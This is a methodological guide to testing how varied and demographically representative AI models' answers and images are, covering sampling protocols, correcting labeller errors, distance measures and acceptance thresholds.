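One explanation for mode collapse is that training rewards each answer separately. If graders give one physicist's name an average score of 0.61 and another's 0.60, a model maximizes its average score by always giving the first name. Graders' tastes can strengthen the effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people prefer conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct. It also found that fine-tuned models' answers are sometimes too varied, so testers can't assume they will be too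 uniform.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that among post-trained models, larger ones generally wrote less varied stories. But a model whose answers vary little may still be able to give the ones it rarely produces. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave six models logic puzzles with several correct solutions. Each model strongly favoured one solution to a puzzle. When an added clue ruled out all but a rarely chosen solution, the models usually found it.

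### Ten answers at once and ten separate requests

Asking for ten answers in one request is cheaper than making ten requests, but it measures how the model composes a list. The model can choose later entries to balance earlier ones, so the list can have the right proportions even though its entries were not chosen independently.

Jang and colleagues varied the length of GPT-4o's lists. When the target was equal shares of the numbers 1 to 5, the distance from it was 0.60 with one entry per list, 0.24 with two and zero with five. Independent draws would rarely be this regular, since five fair draws from five numbers include each number exactly once only about 4 per cent of the time. The order was also almost identical across ten lists of 20 coin flips, mostly alternating between heads and tails.

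A user who asks for one flip gets heads 85 per cent of the time, but a tester who pooled those lists would find about half heads and half tails and might conclude that the model flips a fair coin. Gu and colleagues found the same problem in lists of about 1,000 numbers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The shares over a whole list were sometimes close to equal, but the numbers could repeat in a cycle of ten, and the first entries of different lists did not follow the target.

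If a model's lists of ten physicists always name seven men and then the same three women, 30 per cent of the names are women's, but a user who asks for one physicist may never get a woman.

### Whether to trust a stated distribution

A verbalised distribution could be used both to predict the model's own answers and to estimate the shares in a real population. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both uses in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. They gave models a list of 300 US airports and asked where a traveller would fly.

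In a pilot, Llama 3.3 70B was asked 300 separate times to name one destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. At temperature 0.2, every answer was Chicago O'Hare. At temperature 1, 97 per cent were O'Hare and 3 per cent were Midway, Chicago's other airport. When asked for probabilities instead, the model gave distributions covering 34 or 35 airports, with only about half of the probability on the five most likely. These distributions would be badly wrong as predictions of the model's own answers.

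The consistency of a model's stated distributions is weak evidence that they are accurate estimates of real travel. Repeated requests to the same model gave fairly consistent results, especially for the most likely destinations, but different models disagreed sharply. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama agreed on the most likely destination for only 30 per cent of 20 traveller profiles, and they never had the same top five. When two distributions conflict, at least one must be wrong, even if each model gives consistent answers.

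Huang, Diggans and colleagues did not compare the distributions with real travellers' choices, and they tested only models with downloadable weights. They suggest that stated distributions are most useful where no real data exist, but nobody can check them in those cases. Jang and colleagues' survey results are more encouraging because they were compared with real answers. Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's stated distributions were least accurate, they were closer to the real answers than repeated sampling was (0.34 against 0.49). This gives researchers a reason to ask a model for percentages when they want a rough estimate of public opinion, but someone auditing a product still has to count its answers.

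### A protocol for separate requests

Each request should start a new conversation, because earlier answers affect later ones. In Hou and Tang's puzzles, leaving an earlier answer in the conversation raised that answer's share by 15 to 33 points in one model, Olmo 3.1 32B. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro instead tended to avoid numbers it had just given. If a chat product remembers earlier conversations, the tester should turn that feature off or use fresh accounts.

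Users phrase the same request in many ways, so a test needs several wordings. Jang and colleagues put five open survey questions to four small models, either in one fixed wording or in ten paraphrases. When asked about the respondent's city, Qwen3-8B gave answers about as varied as an even split among 1.5 cities with the fixed wording, and among 11 with the paraphrases. Changes to spacing and punctuation made almost no difference. Answers pooled across wordings come closer to what users as a group receive, but the tester should also report the shares for each wording, because the pooled answers can be balanced even when each wording produces only one answer.

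The order of any options listed in the request also matters. Gu and colleagues asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire" and got mostly "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front, "left" and "right" became the most common answers. Hou and Tang reversed the order in which their puzzles listed the possible values, and the solution they predicted for the new order became 30 to 52 percentage points more common in all six models. Shuffling the options for each request stops one order from deciding the result. But a model that always picks the first option will then appear balanced, so the tester should record the order with each answer and check for this.

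The temperature should stay the same throughout the test and match the setting that users get. Some newer models don't let the tester choose it. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 silently ignore any temperature they receive. A developer's survey of OpenAI's models, in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, found that reasoning models generally don't allow such settings. If a tester sends "temperature 0" to such a model, the setting has no effect, so the report should list the temperature as "default, not adjustable".

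Results in one language don't carry over to another. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, Kimi K2.5's normalised entropy on text requests was 0.78 in English but 0.18 in Chinese. All seven models spread their answers less evenly in Chinese than in English on text requests, but five spread them more evenly on image requests. Translation can also change what a request leaves open. The German word "Krankenschwester" means a female nurse, so a request that uses it specifies the nurse's gender.

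The report should give the exact model version and the dates of the test. OpenAI lists both a general name, "gpt-4o", and dated versions such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". A general name can later point to a different version. OpenAI also shuts down versions, and it set 10 August 2026 as the shutdown date for "gpt-5.3-chat-latest". Saving the complete answers, including refusals, lets other people re-examine the results after a version is shut down.

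Finally, testers should examine the product as well as the bare model that developers reach through a programming interface. Users receive the product's answers, and comparing them with the bare model's helps to show whether a fault comes from the model or from the software around it. A product may add hidden instructions, rewrite requests or run other software, as OpenAI did when it diversified the people in DALL-E's images. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code to pick a random number. The code was correct, but the system that ran it apparently started from the same seed each time, so the results repeated. Telling the models to set the seed from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro but not reliably for Gemini 2.5.

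## Sorting answers into categories and correcting for mistakes

A person or program must put each saved answer into a category before the shares can be calculated. Every labelling method makes mistakes, and even a labeller that is more than 90% accurate can make a model appear to over-represent a group it actually under-represents.

### Labelling text and pictures

A written answer can indicate a person's gender through a stated attribute ("a woman who designs bridges"), a pronoun or a name. Names are the weakest evidence, since Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. Pronouns are better evidence if they refer to the person being classified. In "the nurse handed the patient her chart", "her" probably refers to the patient, so software that only searches for "she" and "her" could mislabel the nurse. Some answers don't indicate gender, so the tester needs a "not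 stated" category.

For pictures, the tester can use human raters, face classifiers or vision-language models. A face classifier such as FairFace learns from photographs labeled by gender, race and age. A vision-language model handles pictures and text together. CLIP, an early example still in wide use, scores how well a picture matches "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and the tester uses the better match as the label. Newer models such as GPT-4o can answer a question about the picture.

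All these methods record appearance. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) calls it "inherently impossible" to assess someone's gender or racial identity from looks alone. Its three raters therefore labelled only perceived gender and race in each video, and could answer "Other" or "Can't answer". A nurse in a generated image has no identity beyond the picture, so the label can only describe how she appears to others. Appearance is also worth measuring because it influences viewers' beliefs.

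A label therefore counts as correct if it matches what careful human raters agree on, and raters agree more about gender than about race. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The four raters in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) reached 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), raters agreed completely on gender, but kappa for race was only 0.53, and the study dropped race from its analysis. Some of a classifier's apparent mistakes on race may reflect how hard race is to judge. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that people disagreed with each other about race in much the same pattern as they disagreed with a classifier.

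A classifier's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) checked three labellers on 1,832 generated faces. FairFace was right on 99.7 per cent for gender and 95.7 per cent for race, CLIP did about as well, and DeepFace scored 92.7 and 87.7 per cent. Yet Huang, Yan and colleagues had found FairFace wrong about race on roughly a fifth of their generated images. The later test was easier because its prompts named the race and gender, as in "a group of three Black women", which probably produced clear-cut faces. It also used only four racial categories, leaving out Middle Eastern and Latino people, whom classifiers often confuse with other groups.

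Vision-language models are less reliable when the category is hard to see. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), two such models' ratings correlated at 0.84 with human ratings for race, gender, profession and age, but only at 0.51 and 0.60 for the remaining categories.

### Refusals, unclear pictures and pictures of nobody

Some answers fit no category, and leaving them out can change the result. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Titan G1 v2 refused nine of 75 prompts, mostly for authority figures. Suppose a model with that many refusals draws men in 33 of the 66 pictures it produces, or half. If it would have drawn men for all nine refused prompts, the share across all 75 would be 56 per cent. A tester should report refusals separately for each prompt, and compare models on the prompts that all of them answered.

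For *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 images with three models, using 100 prompts such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". Two people labelled every image but could not assign a gender to 12.5 per cent of them, because these showed several people, nobody, or no visible face.

For one of the models, Stable Diffusion XL, 68.8 per cent of the images showed men, 12.9 per cent showed women and 18.3 per cent were unusable. Dropping the unusable images gives a share of 15.8 per cent women. Counting them all as men gives 12.9 per cent, and counting them all as women gives 31.2 per cent. If the target is outside that range, as an equal split is here, the conclusion is the same however the unusable images are classified. If the target is inside the range, someone has to look at the unusable images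 more closely.

The reason an image is unusable also matters. A picture of an empty courtroom counts as a failure because it doesn't answer a request for a lawyer, while a picture of a lawyer from behind is a valid answer with an unclear gender. For a group picture, the tester should decide before labelling whether to count everyone or only the main figure.

### How testing tools compare with human labels

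Lyu and colleagues used their human labels to check seven automatic tools. For each prompt, they divided the difference between the numbers of men and women by the total, then averaged the results over the 100 prompts. This bias score is 0 if every prompt gives equal shares and 1 if every prompt gives only one gender. The last column of the table compares each tool's score for the model Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 with the score from human labels, 0.631.

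| Tool | Clear images kept, % | Unusable images rejected, % | Accuracy on men, % | Accuracy on women, % | Error in bias score, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100 | 0 | 97.5 | 90.2 | −4.9 |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1 | 98.1 | 99.7 | 94.3 | +26.9 |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2 | 45.1 | 96.5 | 37.4 | +13.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7 | 38.3 | 98.8 | 88.3 | +4.9 |
| Face++ | 97.9 | 71.2 | 98.1 | 77.1 | −5.9 |
| MiVOLO | 98.9 | 15.0 | 98.8 | 81.4 | −2.9 |
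| FairFace | 98.4 | 71.6 | 98.7 | 88.3 | −5.5 |

Every tool was less accurate on women than on men. The most accurate one, CLIP-Prob, also had the largest error in its bias score, because it discards any image on which CLIP is less than 90 per cent confident. This removed four-fifths of the clear images and made Dreamlike, the least biased of the three models, look like the second most biased. The small number of images left probably explains part of the error. With 20 images per prompt, a model equally likely to show a man or a woman would score 0.18 on average by chance, but with four it would score 0.375.

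An accurate overall score can hide mistakes that cancel out. MiVOLO's bias score for Dreamlike was closer to the truth than FairFace's, but its estimate of the share of men for a typical prompt was off by about 10 percentage points, compared with about five for FairFace.

Lyu and colleagues then built their own tool, which rejects images with no clear face or with several people, crops the rest to one person and uses CLIP to assign gender. Its bias scores were within 1.3 per cent of those from human labels for all three models. But they designed it after studying the other tools' failures on the same images, so it may do less well on new ones.

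### The correction for two categories

Better filtering doesn't stop a labeller from mistaking women for men, but a tester who knows how often this happens can correct the share. Let t be the true share of women, meaning the share that human raters would find, and let p be the share the labeller reports. The labeller is right on a fraction w of the women and a fraction m of the men. The pictures with the label "woman" consist of correctly labelled women and mislabelled men, so

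p = t × w + (1 − t) × (1 − m).

Solving for t gives

t = (p + m − 1) / (w + m − 1).

The true share of a category equals (measured share + accuracy on the other category − 1) / (accuracy on this category + accuracy on the other category − 1). Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimates based on imperfect tests.

Suppose a labeller marks 12 per cent of a model's pictures of physicists as showing women, and that it correctly labels 90 per cent of women and 95 per cent of men. The corrected share of women is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2 per cent. If the target is 10 per cent, the correction lowers the representation ratio from 1.2 to 0.82, which changes the result from over-representation to under-representation.

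The raw figure is too high because there are so many more men to mislabel. In 1,000 pictures of 82 women and 918 men, the labeller mistakes 8 women for men and 46 men for women, so it reports 120 women. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw figure overstates the share of women when the true share is below (1 − m) / (2 − m − w) and understates it when the true share is above that, where m and w are the shares of men and women labelled correctly. With these accuracies, the threshold is one third.

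The formula can also produce impossible results. If the labeller had found only 3 per cent women, the corrected share would be −2.4 per cent. This can happen by chance when the true share is close to zero, but it may also mean that the accuracy figures are wrong for these pictures.

### CLEAM, a version for image models

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, applied the same correction to generated images and called the method CLEAM. To test it, they had people label about 9,000 images each from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, which generate faces without a prompt, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. They drew 30 batches of 400 images, ran a classifier on each batch, averaged the 30 measured shares and corrected the average with the formula. For a 95 per cent interval, they multiplied the standard deviation of the batch shares by 1.96, divided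 by √30, added the result to and subtracted it from the uncorrected average, and then corrected both ends with the same formula.

| Images | Classifier | Accuracy on women and men, % | Women, human labels, % | Women, raw, % | Women, corrected, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | ResNet-18 | 94.7 and 98.3 | 64.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| StyleGAN2 | VGG-16 | 80.1 and 91.9 | 64.2 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual" | CLIP | 99.8 and 97.5 | 18.6 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
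| Stable Diffusion, "a person" | CLIP | 99.8 and 97.5 | 54.8 | 55.6 | 54.8 |

Teo and colleagues express errors as a percentage of the true share. For StyleGAN2 with ResNet-18, the correction cut the error from 4.98 to 0.62 per cent. Across four prompt wordings for Stable Diffusion, the average error fell from 5.75 to 0.44 per cent. The raw interval for StyleGAN2 (60.2 to 61.8 per cent) didn't contain the true share, but the corrected interval (62.9 to 64.6 per cent) did. Generating more images would have narrowed the raw interval without correcting its error.

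*Fairness is in the details* (2025) points out that correcting for a classifier's mistakes can increase the measured bias as well as reduce it. Nearly two-thirds of the faces StyleGAN2 generated were women, but with the weaker classifier the split looked almost equal before correction.

CLEAM assumes that a classifier is as accurate on generated images as on the real photographs used to measure its accuracy. Teo and colleagues checked this against their human labels, and the figures were close. ResNet-18's accuracy on men was 98.3 per cent for photographs, 98.4 for images from StyleGAN2 and 96.6 for images from StyleSwin. But this was a favourable test, because both generators and the classifier were trained on the same collection of celebrity portraits. The assumption is riskier for images unlike those portraits, such as pictures of firefighters in helmets.

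Small differences in the labeller's accuracy matter a lot when a group is small. In the physicist example, if the labeller classified 97 per cent of men correctly instead of 95 per cent, the corrected share of women would be 10.3 per cent, just above the target.

### Checking the labeller on the images under test

The safest way to find the accuracies is to have people label a sample of the model's own output. CLEAM's interval treats the accuracies as exactly known, but a small sample leaves them uncertain. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend includes this uncertainty. If the accuracies of 90 and 95 per cent were estimated from 100 women and 100 men, the interval for the share of female physicists would run from about 2 to 12 per cent, however many pictures the model generated. With 1,000 of each, it would run from about 6.6 to 9.6 per cent and exclude the 10 per cent target.

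Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the accuracy on men, who appear in most of the pictures, so extra human labels are most useful for pictures of men. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how many from each category to check.

With three or more categories, the tester needs to know, for each true category, how often the labeller gives each wrong label as well as the right one. A label's measured share is the sum, over all true categories, of the category's true share multiplied by the rate at which the labeller gives that label to answers in the category. Solving these equations together gives the true shares. Teo and colleagues set out this extension but didn't test it, because they lacked suitable labelled data.

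Comparing two models is easier than comparing one model with a target, provided the labeller is equally accurate on both. The term 1 − m then cancels, and the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by w + m − 1. With the accuracies from the example, a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 8.5 points, which is too small but in the right direction. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) relies on similar reasoning when it compares faces generated under different conditions.

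If the labeller's accuracies differ between two models, using the same correction for both can make the comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this for language models that grade other models' answers as right or wrong. On a set of biology questions, using a shared correction ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence. The error grows as w + m − 1 shrinks, so a weak labeller makes it larger. A tester who compares two image models should therefore have people label a sample of images from each.

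## Measuring the gap and deciding whether it is acceptable

After sorting the answers and correcting the counts for labelling mistakes, a tester compares two lists of shares, the model's and the target's. Several formulas turn the difference into a single number, and the choice of formula can change which of two models appears closer to the target. Suppose a model has given 200 answers that fall into four categories, and the proportional target comes from a reference population.

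| Category | Answers | Share, % | Target, % | Difference, points | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 75 | 60 | +15 | 1.25 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 20 | −5 | 0.75 |
| C | 15 | 7.5 | 12 | −4.5 | 0.63 |
| D | 5 | 2.5 | 8 | −5.5 | 0.31 |

The representation ratio is a category's share of the answers divided by its share in the target. Category D appears less than a third as often as it should.

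### What each measure shows and hides

In the formulas below, pᵢ is the share of the answers in category i and qᵢ is the target share. In these symbols, total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The total variation distance here is (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.045 + 0.055) / 2 = 0.15, so 15 per cent of the answers, or 30 of the 200, would have to change category to match the target. The distance from a uniform target of 25 per cent per category is 0.50. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) warns that some authors leave out the half, which doubles every value, so a tester should check the formula before comparing published figures.

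Total variation is easy to explain, but it can hide the loss of a small group. If the model gave 136, 40, 24 and 0 answers, category D would have no answers, yet the distance would be only 0.08, about half that of the original batch. The representation ratio for D would show the loss by falling to 0. But ratios for small groups are unstable. In the original batch, two more answers in category D would raise its ratio from 0.31 to 0.44.

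Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratios, weighting each category by its share of the answers:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ).

KL divergence is 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit. It is 0.086 bits for the example, but swapping p and q gives 0.105, so the tester has to report the direction. The direction matters most when a category is missing. For the batch without category D, the formula as written gives 0.12, but the reversed formula gives infinity because it divides by zero.

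Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem. It compares each list of shares with the midpoint between them, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2, and averages the two results:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

It is the same in both directions and, with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 to 1. However, its values are hard to interpret. The example scores 0.023, which looks negligible even though category D has lost more than two-thirds of its share.

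Normalised entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k for k categories, is 0.57 in the example. Like plain entropy, its built-in target is equal shares. It also doesn't depend on which category has which share. If categories A and D swapped their counts of 150 and 5, and B and C swapped theirs, entropy would still be 0.57, but the total variation distance from the proportional target would rise from 0.15 to 0.70.

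*A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs* (Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü, 2025) uses normalised entropy to score pictures made with the prompt "The face of a nurse" for gender, four ethnic groups and three age bands. The paper shows that this score equals 1 minus a normalised Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares, which makes equal shares the explicit target, but it still describes a score of 1 as "maximum fairness". A model that matched the American nursing workforce, which is 87 per cent women, would score only 0.56 for gender, and a top score for age would require a third of the nurses to be 55 or older.

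The next table shows scores for four batches of 200 answers. All the measures except entropy use the proportional target of 60, 20, 12 and 8 per cent.

| Batch | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler, bits | Jensen–Shannon, bits | Smallest ratio | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, 30, 15, 5 | 0.15 | 0.086 | 0.023 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 136, 40, 24, 0 | 0.08 | 0.123 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.60 |
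| 120, 40, 24, 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0.35 | 0.440 | 0.106 | 0.42 | 1 |

The batch without category D scores better than the original on total variation and entropy, but worse on both divergences and the smallest ratio. A sensible report gives total variation as the overall figure, with the ratio for every category beside it, and includes entropy only if the tester has chosen equal shares.

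None of these measures shows whether the model depicts each group equally well. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, prove that a model can have exactly the right shares and still imitate one group much worse than another. In their simplest example, two groups each make up half of the output. On a version of Jensen–Shannon divergence that runs from 0 to 2, the model's output for one group is 0.02 from the real data and its output for the other is 1.98. They also tested models that generate faces and biographies. After they discarded outputs to get the right shares of women and men, realism and variety still differed between the two groups.

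### How much of the gap is chance

Even a model whose true shares matched the target would rarely produce exactly 120, 40, 24 and 16 answers, so its measured distance would almost always be above zero. The distance would average about 0.04 with 200 answers and about 0.13 with 20. A distance of 0.13 from 20 answers is therefore no evidence of a fault, although it is close to the 0.15 in the example.

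These averages come from random variation in each count. With n answers, the observed share of a category differs from its true share q by about 0.8 × √(q(1 − q)/n) on average. For 200 answers, this is 0.028 for category A, 0.023 for B, 0.018 for C and 0.015 for D. Half the sum is 0.042. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2012) gives an exact formula for the average difference, and its results are nearly the same as this approximation even for 20 answers.

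The tester can get a quick estimate that doesn't depend on the target by halving a worst-case formula in *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016). The average distance due to chance is at most about √((k − 1)/(2πn)), where k is the number of categories and n is the number of answers per request. The table gives the n needed to keep this distance at or below a chosen level.

| Categories | Answers for a chance distance of 0.05 | Answers for a chance distance of 0.02 |
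|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 400 |
| 4 | 190 | 1,190 |
| 7 | 380 | 2,390 |
| 28 | 1,720 | 10,740 |

These figures are averages, so many batches will do worse. With four categories, a stricter bound from Berend and Kontorovich implies that about 2,000 answers are enough for the observed shares to be within 0.05 of the true ones at least 95 per cent of the time. The bound is cautious because it holds for any shares. All of these calculations assume that each answer comes from a separate request, because names from the same list influence one another.

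The chi-square test is the usual way to ask whether chance alone could explain a gap. For each category, the tester squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The sum for the example is

30²/120 + 10²/40 + 9²/24 + 11²/16 = 20.9.

With four categories, the test has three degrees of freedom, since the fourth count follows from the other three. A proportional model would average 3 on this test, exceed 7.8 about once in 20 batches and reach 20.9 about once in 9,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the example. But chi-square doesn't measure the size of the gap, because it also grows with the number of answers. If the model gave 2,000 answers in the same shares, the result would be 209.

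### Answers on a scale

When the categories have an order, as on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), some wrong answers are closer than others. Total variation ignores this, whereas Wasserstein distance measures how far the answers would have to move along the scale to match the target. If the steps are one unit apart, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative shares:

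W = Σ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|,

where Pᵢ is the share of the model's answers at or below point i and Qᵢ is the same share in the target.

Suppose that half of a population answers 1 and the other half answers 5.

| Model's answers | Average answer (target: 3) | Wasserstein distance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Half 2, half 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first two models tie on Wasserstein distance. To match the target, every answer of 3 has to move two steps, while half of the answers of 1 have to move four steps and the rest can stay, so both average two steps. Total variation rates the model that always answers 1 as closer to the target, because half of the population answers 1 and nobody answers 3. But it also gives the third model the worst possible score, although that model's answers show the same division of opinion in a milder form. Comparing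 averages would be the worst method, since a model that always answers 3 has exactly the right average even though nobody in the population gives that answer.

When answers are ordered, a tester should therefore report both distances. OpinionQA, a benchmark that compares models' opinions with those of survey respondents, bases its score on Wasserstein distance alone, so that score would not distinguish the first two models. Wasserstein distance also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, and respondents may not see them that way. It makes no sense for categories such as race or nationality, because the result would depend on the order in which the tester listed them.

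### Opposite errors can cancel

Most tests use many requests, so the tester has to combine the results, and pooling them can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose that a model draws 100 nurses, all women, and 100 aircraft pilots, all men. In the American labour figures, 87 per cent of nurses and 7 per cent of pilots are women, so the model has drawn 13 women too many for nurses and 7 too few for pilots. Pooling the pictures gives 50 per cent women against a combined target of 47 per cent, a total variation distance of only 0.03.

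Averaging the signed differences, +13 and −7, gives the same misleading 3 points. The tester should instead calculate the distance for each request and then average the distances, which gives (0.13 + 0.07)/2 = 0.10. When the requests have equal weight, the pooled distance can never be larger than this average. A single bad result can still go unnoticed in an average of many good ones, so the report should also list the worst requests.

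The drawback of calculating the distances separately is that chance differences no longer cancel out either. If a tester makes 50 requests with 20 answers each, and each request has the four-category target from the example, a perfectly proportional model will have an average distance of about 0.13. More requests make that average steadier, but only more answers per request bring it closer to zero. With the same 1,000 answers, the tester could use five requests with 200 answers each and reduce the distance due to chance to 0.04, but would then learn about only five requests.

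### Groups that intersect

A model can have the right shares of women and men, and of young and old people, and still get the combinations wrong. Suppose the target for a set of pictures is equal shares of all four combinations of gender and age. If half the people are young women and the other half are old men, the shares for gender and for age each match the target exactly. But there are no old women or young men, and the total variation distance over the four combinations is 0.5.

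Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, propose a measure that searches for such gaps. Multi-group proportional representation, or MPR, is the largest difference between the generated pictures and a reference set that any rule in a chosen family can find. In symbols,

MPR = max over c of |average of c(x) over the generated pictures − average of c(x) over the reference|,

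where each rule c assigns a number to a picture x according to the attributes of the person in it. The family of rules determines how finely the measure divides people.

One such family is decision trees that ask a fixed number of yes-or-no questions, such as "female?" or "old?", and then output +1 or −1. Jung and colleagues prove that, for trees with ℓ questions, the tester can find the score by calculating the total variation distance over the combinations of each set of ℓ attributes and doubling the largest distance. The score runs from 0 to 2. In the example of young women and old men, it is 0 with one question and 1 with two.

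They applied MPR to 1,000 portraits for each of several words. Their reference was FairFace's test photographs, which have a balanced mix of gender, age and race. For "terrorist", Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.48 when the only question was whether the person looked Middle Eastern, which corresponds to a difference of 24 percentage points from the reference. With three questions, on whether the person looked male, Indian or Middle Eastern, the score was 0.79, or a total variation distance of about 0.40. Extra questions can never lower the true score, so some increase is automatic, but this one is much larger than chance would produce with 1,000 pictures. The choice of questions also shows the tester where the gap is, which a single distance over all groups does not.

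Finer groups need far more pictures. Two genders, two age bands and seven races make 28 combinations, and reducing the chance distance over all 28 to 0.02 takes nearly 11,000 pictures, as the table above shows. Jung and colleagues put the number of combinations at over 7 billion for one set of 27 attributes, so testing all of them would take billions of pictures. In their experiment with portraits of chief executives, estimates from deeper trees were further from the result obtained with 5,000 pictures. Limiting the number of questions reduces the number of pictures needed, but a tree with three questions cannot detect a gap that appears only in a combination of four attributes. Labelling errors also compound when attributes are combined, and the classifier Jung and colleagues used was right about race for only 77 per cent of the FairFace test photographs.

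The result also depends on the reference. Jung and colleagues asked for pictures of a programmer of the ENIAC, an early computer whose six programmers were women. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.40 for gender against equal shares and 0.69 against the top 100 Google image results. A modified version, Fair Diffusion, scored 0.03 and 0.32. They describe the Google results as historically accurate and containing only women, but Fair Diffusion's nearly equal split would then have scored about 1.0 against them. By their formula, a score of 0.32 means that only about two-thirds of the people in the Google results were women, so both models were further from the real, all-female team than their scores against Google.

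### Deciding in advance how close is close enough

Someone has to set a limit before a distance of 0.15 can count as a pass or a fail. Smith and colleagues distinguish "target fairness", where a study names an ideal and measures the distance from it, from "threshold fairness", where it also states how much deviation is acceptable. They found that studies commonly measured the distance without setting a threshold, and they identified two that most clearly set one.

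A target alone is enough for exploring a model's faults or comparing models. A threshold for an acceptable gap becomes necessary when someone claims that a model is fair, approves it for use or reports that a fix has worked. Without a threshold, any reduction in the gap can pass for success. A drop from 0.50 to 0.40 is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the remaining gap is acceptable.

The distinction between target fairness and threshold fairness is harder to apply than it sounds. Naik and Nushi's audit counted how many occupations came within 5 per cent of workforce figures, and Smith and colleagues list it as target fairness in one place and threshold fairness in another. A tester who sets a limit for each occupation must also say how many occupations have to meet it for the model to pass. For a target of 13 per cent male nurses, "within 5 per cent" could mean either 8 to 18 per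 cent or 12.35 to 13.65 per cent.

Vérine and colleagues define a tolerance band for each group, so that every group's share must be within δ of its target. For equal shares, they require that no two groups' shares differ by more than δ. A band with a fixed number of percentage points is stricter for large groups than for small ones. With a band of 5 points, category D could fall from 8 to 3 per cent and still pass, and with a band of 8 points it could disappear and still pass.

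A band based on the representation ratio has the opposite weakness, because it allows wide gaps for large groups. Drug regulators treat two versions of a medicine as equivalent if the ratio of the drug levels they produce in the body, including its margin of error, lies between 0.80 and 1.25. In the example, this range would allow 6.4 to 10 per cent for category D and 48 to 75 per cent for category A. The example's 75 per cent for category A would just pass, although it is 15 points too high. A tester who cares about both large and small groups can require answers to meet both bands. The regulators' limits have no special authority here, so the tester still has to justify the limits chosen.

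*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) suggests starting from the smallest difference that would change a decision. In one of its examples, researchers want to know whether acidity explains why a drug weakens muscle. Earlier work indicates that weakening muscle would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, so they set the limit at 0.1. A tester could likewise set a limit using evidence about how much a change in the mix of pictures alters viewers' beliefs. Without such evidence, the tester can ask the people affected, or the company that will use the model, how large a gap would make them reject it.

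The width of the band should also reflect the uncertainty of the reference figure. Gaps in the records leave the share of white physicians in the United States uncertain by 8.5 points, so a band of one point around a single figure would be more precise than the data allow. But the tester should not use a small sample as a reason to widen the band, because that would make the least thorough test the easiest to pass.

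The tester should set the band before seeing any results, as *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends for tests of this kind. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to choose a band that the model's results already fall within. The written plan should also fix the distance measure, the requests, the number of answers and what to do if the result is inconclusive.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show a match

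Suppose the model had given only 40 answers, split 30, 6, 3 and 1, the same shares as before. The total variation distance is still 0.15, but chi-square is now 4.2. A proportional model would reach that value about a quarter of the time, so the difference is "not significant". (The usual chi-square calculation is rough with so few answers, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its precision.) It would be wrong to report that the model matched the target, because the smaller test had less chance of detecting the gap.

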